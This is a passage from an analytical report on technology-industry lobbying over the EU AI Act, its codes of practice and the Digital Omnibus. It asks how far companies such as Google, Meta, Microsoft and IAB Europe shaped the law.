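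The increase since 2023 may also be partly due to better registration. More than 4,000 organisations of all kinds joined the register in 2025, largely because of the new transparency rules, as Kergueno noted. Some of them may have lobbied for years without declaring it. But new registrations can't explain the whole increase, because the ten biggest spenders in the digital industry declared €49 million in 2025, up from €40 million two years earlier, according to *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025).

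Meta spent the most on lobbying in 2025, at €10 million, and Microsoft declared €7 million. Each had added €2 million since 2023. Google declared €4.5 million, according to AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025*. DigitalEurope was also among the top ten spenders, so it spent at least €2 million, and it had raised its budget by €1.2 million. The industry employed the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, up from 699 in 2023 (Digital Watch).

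These sums cover all of an organisation's lobbying at EU level, from telecoms to consumer law, not just its work on the AI Act. Microsoft's €7 million, for instance, also covers its lobbying for faster data centre permits, which it has told the Commission are a "strategic priority". The register does not require lobbyists to divide their spending by law, so nobody outside the companies can say what share went on AI.

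The 2026 figures cover only the largest spenders. As of May, 23 technology companies and associations had each declared spending of at least €1 million, according to LobbyControl. Their combined €73 million was 57.8% more than in 2020, but it is not comparable with the earlier €151 million because it leaves out hundreds of smaller organisations. Meta still declared at least €10 million and Microsoft €7 million, while Google had added €1 million within a year.

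### IAB Europe on the same scale

The last available figures for IAB Europe run to September 2021 and come from its register entry, reproduced in LobbyFacts' *Interactive Advertising Bureau Europe (IAB Europe)*. LobbyFacts also has archived entries for CCIA (*Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA)*) and, as a civil society comparison, EDRi (*European Digital Rights (EDRi)*). The meetings in the table are with the Commission, on all subjects.

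| Organisation | Declared spending | Financial year | Full-time lobbyists | Commission meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAB Europe | €300,000–399,999 | 2019 | 1 | 20 |
| EDRi | €300,000–399,999 | 2020 | 5.5 | 22 |
| CCIA | €400,000–499,999 | 2018 | 4 | 49 |

IAB Europe declared about as much lobbying spending as EDRi. Meta declared about €4.25 million in 2020, roughly fourteen times what IAB Europe had declared the year before. IAB Europe's 20 meetings since December 2014 average only about three a year, and CCIA had more than twice as many.

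The entry listed AI among IAB Europe's interests, alongside privacy, disinformation and the Digital Services Act, so the association was probably following the AI Act from early on. It is unclear how often it met lawmakers about AI. It was not among the ten organisations with the most AI meetings in Parliament up to January 2023, so it had at most nine meetings on record and may have had none. Its spending and staff may have changed considerably since 2019.

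IAB Europe's own entry would not include lobbying by its national members. IAB Ireland, for example, declared on Ireland's Lobbying.ie that it had met several Irish members of the European Parliament about the importance of personalised advertising. Emma Ascroft of Yahoo, the vice-chair of IAB Europe's Policy Committee, took part as a member of the Irish association's policy council.

Even a complete list of meetings would mainly show who got them and how often. It would count a courtesy visit the same as a detailed discussion of an article of the Act. Kergueno, who wants the Commission to meet a wider range of groups, concedes that access "does not equal legislative impact". Whether the public learns what lobbyists said is often a matter of luck. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of Parliament, told Corporate Europe Observatory that when she met Microsoft staff in March 2023, they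 pressed for voluntary commitments instead of binding rules. Most members have not described their meetings in this way.

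## Did the lobbying change the law?

Lobbying probably weakened some rules on general-purpose AI models and helped delay the duties for high-risk AI systems. It is harder to say whose lobbying had these effects, because several governments and European companies wanted the same changes as Google, Meta and Microsoft. There is no good evidence that IAB Europe changed any part of the AI Act.

A convincing case for influence must show that someone asked for a change before lawmakers made it, that the text then moved towards the request, that the request had a route to lawmakers, such as a meeting or a paper sent to a negotiator, and that no other explanation fits the facts better. A match between request and outcome is not enough, since an association that asks for a delay most governments already want will get it without having changed anything. The test can miss influence, for instance when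 officials drop an idea because they expect companies to fight it.

### General-purpose models in the 2024 text

Shortly before the December 2023 deal, Corporate Europe Observatory argued in *Byte by byte* that big technology companies had mostly prevented "much-needed requirements" for general-purpose models. In March 2023, Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, had proposed classifying systems that write complex texts without human oversight, such as ChatGPT, as high-risk. Microsoft told the Commission that month that the rules should focus on the risk of each application, not on the technology. By June, Parliament had replaced the negotiators' proposal with separate duties for the providers of the underlying models.

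Lobbyists asked early and had plenty of contact with policymakers, and the text changed in the direction they wanted. But there was also a good argument against the March proposal, which lawmakers could see without a lobbyist's help. Axel Voss, a centre-right member of Parliament, objected that it would make many harmless activities high-risk. A chatbot that drafts birthday invitations would have faced the same requirements as software that screens job applicants.

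Papers that Google and Microsoft sent to national governments in autumn 2023 allow a closer check against the final Act.

| Request | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Google: cover only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses | Covers general-purpose models whatever their use |
| Google: reject a separate tier for the most advanced models | Keeps a tier with extra duties |
| Google and Microsoft: remove the disclosure of copyrighted training material | Requires a summary of training content |
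| Microsoft: remove references to independent experts | Lets providers test their models themselves |

The companies lost on most of these points. Microsoft did get what it wanted on independent experts, though the US government had made a similar suggestion in August, that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

Corporate Europe Observatory also found that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks. On 13 October the company sent governments an updated paper that focused on the most capable models, four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering a tier for those models. This is good evidence that Microsoft had access to the talks, but weaker evidence that it influenced them, because it seems to have adjusted its position to the negotiators' plan.

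The main rival explanation is that European governments wanted lighter rules for their own reasons. In November, France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of these models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. France had high hopes for Mistral AI, a start-up that had raised €105 million within four weeks of its founding. Germany had Aleph Alpha, which had recently raised $500 million. Both firms lobbied on the Act. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate compliance costs.

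Corporate Europe Observatory reported all this, but stressed the European firms' American ties. Mistral's founders had worked for Meta and Google, for example, and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt had invested in the company. Such ties don't show that Google or Meta set Mistral's policy, and a young company that builds models has its own reasons to want few duties. Lobbying probably mattered here, but the claim that "Big Tech" undermined the rules overstates the role of one part of the industry.

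How much the rules weakened depends on which earlier version they are compared with. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with LobbyControl, the December deal "severely watered down" most binding obligations on general-purpose AI. The complaint is fair if the deal is compared with the strictest ideas in Parliament. But the Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for these models and the final Act has binding ones, so Google and Microsoft would have done better under the original proposal.

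### The rules closest to advertising

The Act's successive drafts show how the provisions most relevant to advertisers developed. dig.watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) presents most of the drafts side by side.

| Provision | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recital on commercial practices | None | Lawful practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation | Similar, with advertising as an example | The Council's sentence with Parliament's example |
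| Weaknesses that AI may not exploit | Age, physical or mental incapacity | Age, disability, social or economic situation | Also known or predicted personality traits | Age, disability, social or economic situation |
| Recommender systems of the largest social media platforms | Not high-risk | Not high-risk | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| Systems in listed areas | Always high-risk | High-risk unless their output is merely accessory | High-risk if they pose a significant risk | Some are exempt, but never those that profile people |

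Recital 29 of the AI Act looks most like a favour to the advertising industry. The final text combines a sentence the Council added about "common and legitimate commercial practices" with Parliament's words "for example in the field of advertising". It is unclear who suggested the words about advertising, and no request for them from IAB Europe has turned up.

Lobbying is not the only possible explanation. The ban in the 2021 proposal covered only AI systems *intended* to distort people's behaviour. The Council and Parliament both extended it to systems that have this effect without anyone intending it, and to harm that builds up over time. Once the ban no longer depended on intention, lawmakers had a reason to reassure businesses that ordinary persuasion remained legal. The reassurance is also fairly limited, as it covers only practices that already comply with the law.

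The loss of "personality traits" from Parliament's wording may matter more. An advertiser's profile might predict that someone is impulsive, and Parliament's wording would have made it easier to punish a company that exploited that trait and caused significant harm. The final Act follows the Council's narrower list, and again nothing links the change to IAB Europe.

During the trilogue, DOT Europe complained about recent changes to the Act, and negotiators dropped Parliament's proposal on recommender systems, which choose what people see next. But the Council had never supported the proposal, and the Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their recommender systems. Negotiators could have dropped it to avoid regulating the same thing twice. IAB Europe was probably not much involved, since it describes its field as advertising, not online content.

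DOT Europe lost on profiling, which was part of a wider dispute over who decides whether a system in a listed area is high-risk. Many companies wanted flexibility, and Uber called it "problematic" to treat every AI system used in employment as high-risk. During the trilogue, the Commission proposed letting providers conclude, under certain conditions, that their own systems were exempt. Over a hundred civil society organisations called this a dangerous loophole, and Parliament's legal service warned that it left producers "wide room" to decide for themselves.

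Negotiators kept the exemption, which Corporate Europe Observatory counts as a major win for large technology companies. That is plausible, though some exemption makes sense for systems that only perform trivial tasks, such as putting job applications in alphabetical order. The negotiators also limited the exemption by making every listed system that profiles people high-risk. DOT Europe objected to this limit, but it stayed in the law. The limit is a real burden for anyone who uses AI to target job advertisements. IAB Europe has no known part in the dispute.

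### Guidance and the two codes

Once the Act was in force, lobbyists turned to the documents that explain how to apply it. In its February 2025 guidelines on the banned practices, the Commission wrote that AI-personalised advertising is not inherently manipulative if it avoids the subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques and the exploitation of weaknesses that Article 5 forbids. IAB Europe's members probably welcomed this, but it mostly applies the recital to a common case, so it is little evidence that new lobbying had an effect.

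Lobbying more plausibly influenced the GPAI Code. Nearly 400 organisations took part in the drafting, but only companies that build models were invited to workshops with the working group chairs, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The reported list of invitees had just over thirty companies, about half of them American. The other participants attended crowded online meetings where they couldn't unmute themselves, and submitted questions in advance for others to vote on. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 said the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible.

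In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other stakeholders did outnumber the developers, but they did not have more access to the chairs. Some separate meetings with the developers were reasonable, because developers know the models best and would have to carry out the Code. It is harder to defend the failure to circulate minutes of those meetings, which participants said the organisers had promised.

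The groups also compared drafts with confidential lobbying papers. Google and Microsoft had asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved from the risks that providers must assess to a list of optional ones. The third draft made this change and also softened the copyright rules. Companies now only had to make reasonable efforts to get information about third-party datasets, instead of carrying out "due diligence" on them.

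Influence seems more likely than not, because the request about discrimination was so specific and the companies had such direct access. The drafters may have had a legal reason, since the Act ties these serious risks to the special capabilities of the most powerful models, and much simpler systems can discriminate too. But the companies had unusual leverage, because a voluntary code is of little use if the main developers reject it. One civil society participant thought the drafters wanted to give the companies just enough to get them to sign. Meta still refused to sign the final Code.

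Another charge concerns possible conflicts of interest among the consultants who helped the Commission run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had worked with Microsoft, which gave it a partner award in 2024. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a problem from a democratic point of view. Wavestone declined to say what it did for the AI Office, citing customer privacy. The other two consultancies did not reply, and the Commission had not answered by publication. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised comments, so these ties are much weaker evidence of influence than the changes between drafts.

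The groups do not mention IAB Europe in their account of the GPAI Code. IAB Europe had more at stake in the labelling rules, which it had criticised in July 2025. Those rules contain no general exemption for advertising, and the Transparency Code could not have added one, because a voluntary code cannot override Article 50. The Commission's guidelines on the article include an advertising example. According to Gleiss Lutz, it involves a non-European advertising company that generates an avatar of a celebrity for advertisements shown in the EU and elsewhere.

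The final guidelines appear lenient towards generated backgrounds, which is close to what EuroCommerce had requested weeks earlier. EuroCommerce therefore has a better claim to having influenced this outcome than IAB Europe, whose request was much vaguer. But the Commission was already worried about too many labels when it wrote its draft, so it may have needed little persuading.

### The AI omnibus

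The campaign groups' most detailed case concerns the Digital Omnibus. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compares eight of the Commission's proposed changes with industry lobbying papers. According to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), seven of the eight closely match the positions of large technology companies. The eighth would make it easier to automate decisions about people, and Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl thought insurers' lobbying had been decisive there.

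Only three of the eight changes concern the AI Act. One is the delay to the high-risk duties. CCIA and DigitalEurope had both asked for at least twelve months between the publication of technical standards and the start of these duties, and Meta had asked for a complete pause. The Commission then proposed to tie the dates to the availability of standards. The associations had made their requests in the Commission's own consultation, so it is clear how the requests reached it. But the standards were late, which gave the Commission a practical reason for a delay, and the US government was also pressing for a pause. The companies probably influenced the form of the delay more than the decision to delay.

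The Commission also proposed to drop the requirement that providers enter systems in a public database when the systems fall in listed areas but the providers consider them exempt from the high-risk rules. DOT Europe had asked for exactly this change, and DigitalEurope wanted to abolish registration altogether. Microsoft had argued as early as 2023 that companies should have to show their assessments only when authorities asked. These narrow requests are better evidence of lobbying influence than the general calls for delay, because fewer people would have thought of them independently. However, the groups overstate the effect when they write that the change would remove "any possibility of public oversight". The public would no longer have been able to see which systems providers considered exempt, but authorities could still have demanded the provider's written assessment.

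The remaining change would let more companies use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in AI systems. Google and the Information Technology Industry Council, a US trade association, had asked for this to cover all AI systems instead of only high-risk ones. The groups say the Commission proposed this, but the passage they quote from its proposal covers only high-risk systems, so it doesn't support their claim.

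A larger weakness of their method is that they looked for requests that resembled the proposals and did not count the requests that the Commission ignored. A company that asks for fifty things will get some of them by chance. Some of the matches are also loose. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse people's requests for their own data if answering took disproportionate effort. The Commission proposed to let companies refuse when people abuse the right to request their data, an idea the German government had backed. These tests are different, since an honest request could also take disproportionate effort to answer.

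The comparison also stops at the Commission's proposal, which Parliament and the Council then changed. Companies got their delay, but with fixed dates, and the grace period for marking was shorter than the associations had wanted. The new ban on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images made the Act stricter. Machinery makers probably got at least part of what they wanted, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also amends the machinery regulation, which the Commission had not proposed.

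The industry clearly gained from the omnibus but did not write it. When the Commission presented its plans, CCIA Europe was already asking for "even bolder simplification measures", according to The Brussels Times' *EU wants fewer cookies but some warn of 'biggest attack'*. The group may have been disappointed, or it may just have been making an ordinary opening bid.

The Business and Human Rights Centre invited the companies and associations named in the comparison to respond, but Google, Meta and Microsoft did not. DigitalEurope denied that it mainly represents large technology companies, but this denial does not address whether the Commission adopted the requests.

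The groups never mention IAB Europe in the comparison, even though one of the proposed changes concerns cookies. They instead quote Google, which wanted to be able to measure audiences and limit how often people see an advertisement without needing their consent for either. The Commission proposed an exemption for websites that measure their own audience. IAB Europe published its position on the omnibus in February 2026, three months after the proposal, so its paper cannot have prompted the change. The association may have lobbied on cookies earlier, but that would concern privacy law, not the AI Act.

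### What IAB Europe replied to

In February 2026, the campaign groups accused IAB Europe by name over a different law, the planned Digital Fairness Act, which may restrict addictive design on social media. *Addicted to the algorithm* (Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, 2026) described how technology companies and their associations were lobbying against the act. The Business and Human Rights Centre asked IAB Europe to respond to this report, not to the January comparison.

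In its statement of 20 February, IAB Europe responded to one allegation, that it opposes letting consumers opt out of personalised advertising. It said that people already have this right under the GDPR and that its own Transparency & Consent Framework helps them use it. This is a fair answer to the accusation as worded, but opting out on every website can still be tedious, and IAB Europe has opposed the proposal to let people set their choice once in their browser.

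In the statement, IAB Europe also opposes a duty to assess whether consumers are vulnerable, arguing that companies would often have to process more personal data, some of it sensitive, to find out who needs protection. This is a real difficulty for checks on individuals, but a company could examine whether an advertising method tends to harm children or people in debt without identifying any of them.

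In the statement, IAB Europe does not mention its lobbying on the AI Act, but the report it was answering contained no allegations about that lobbying.
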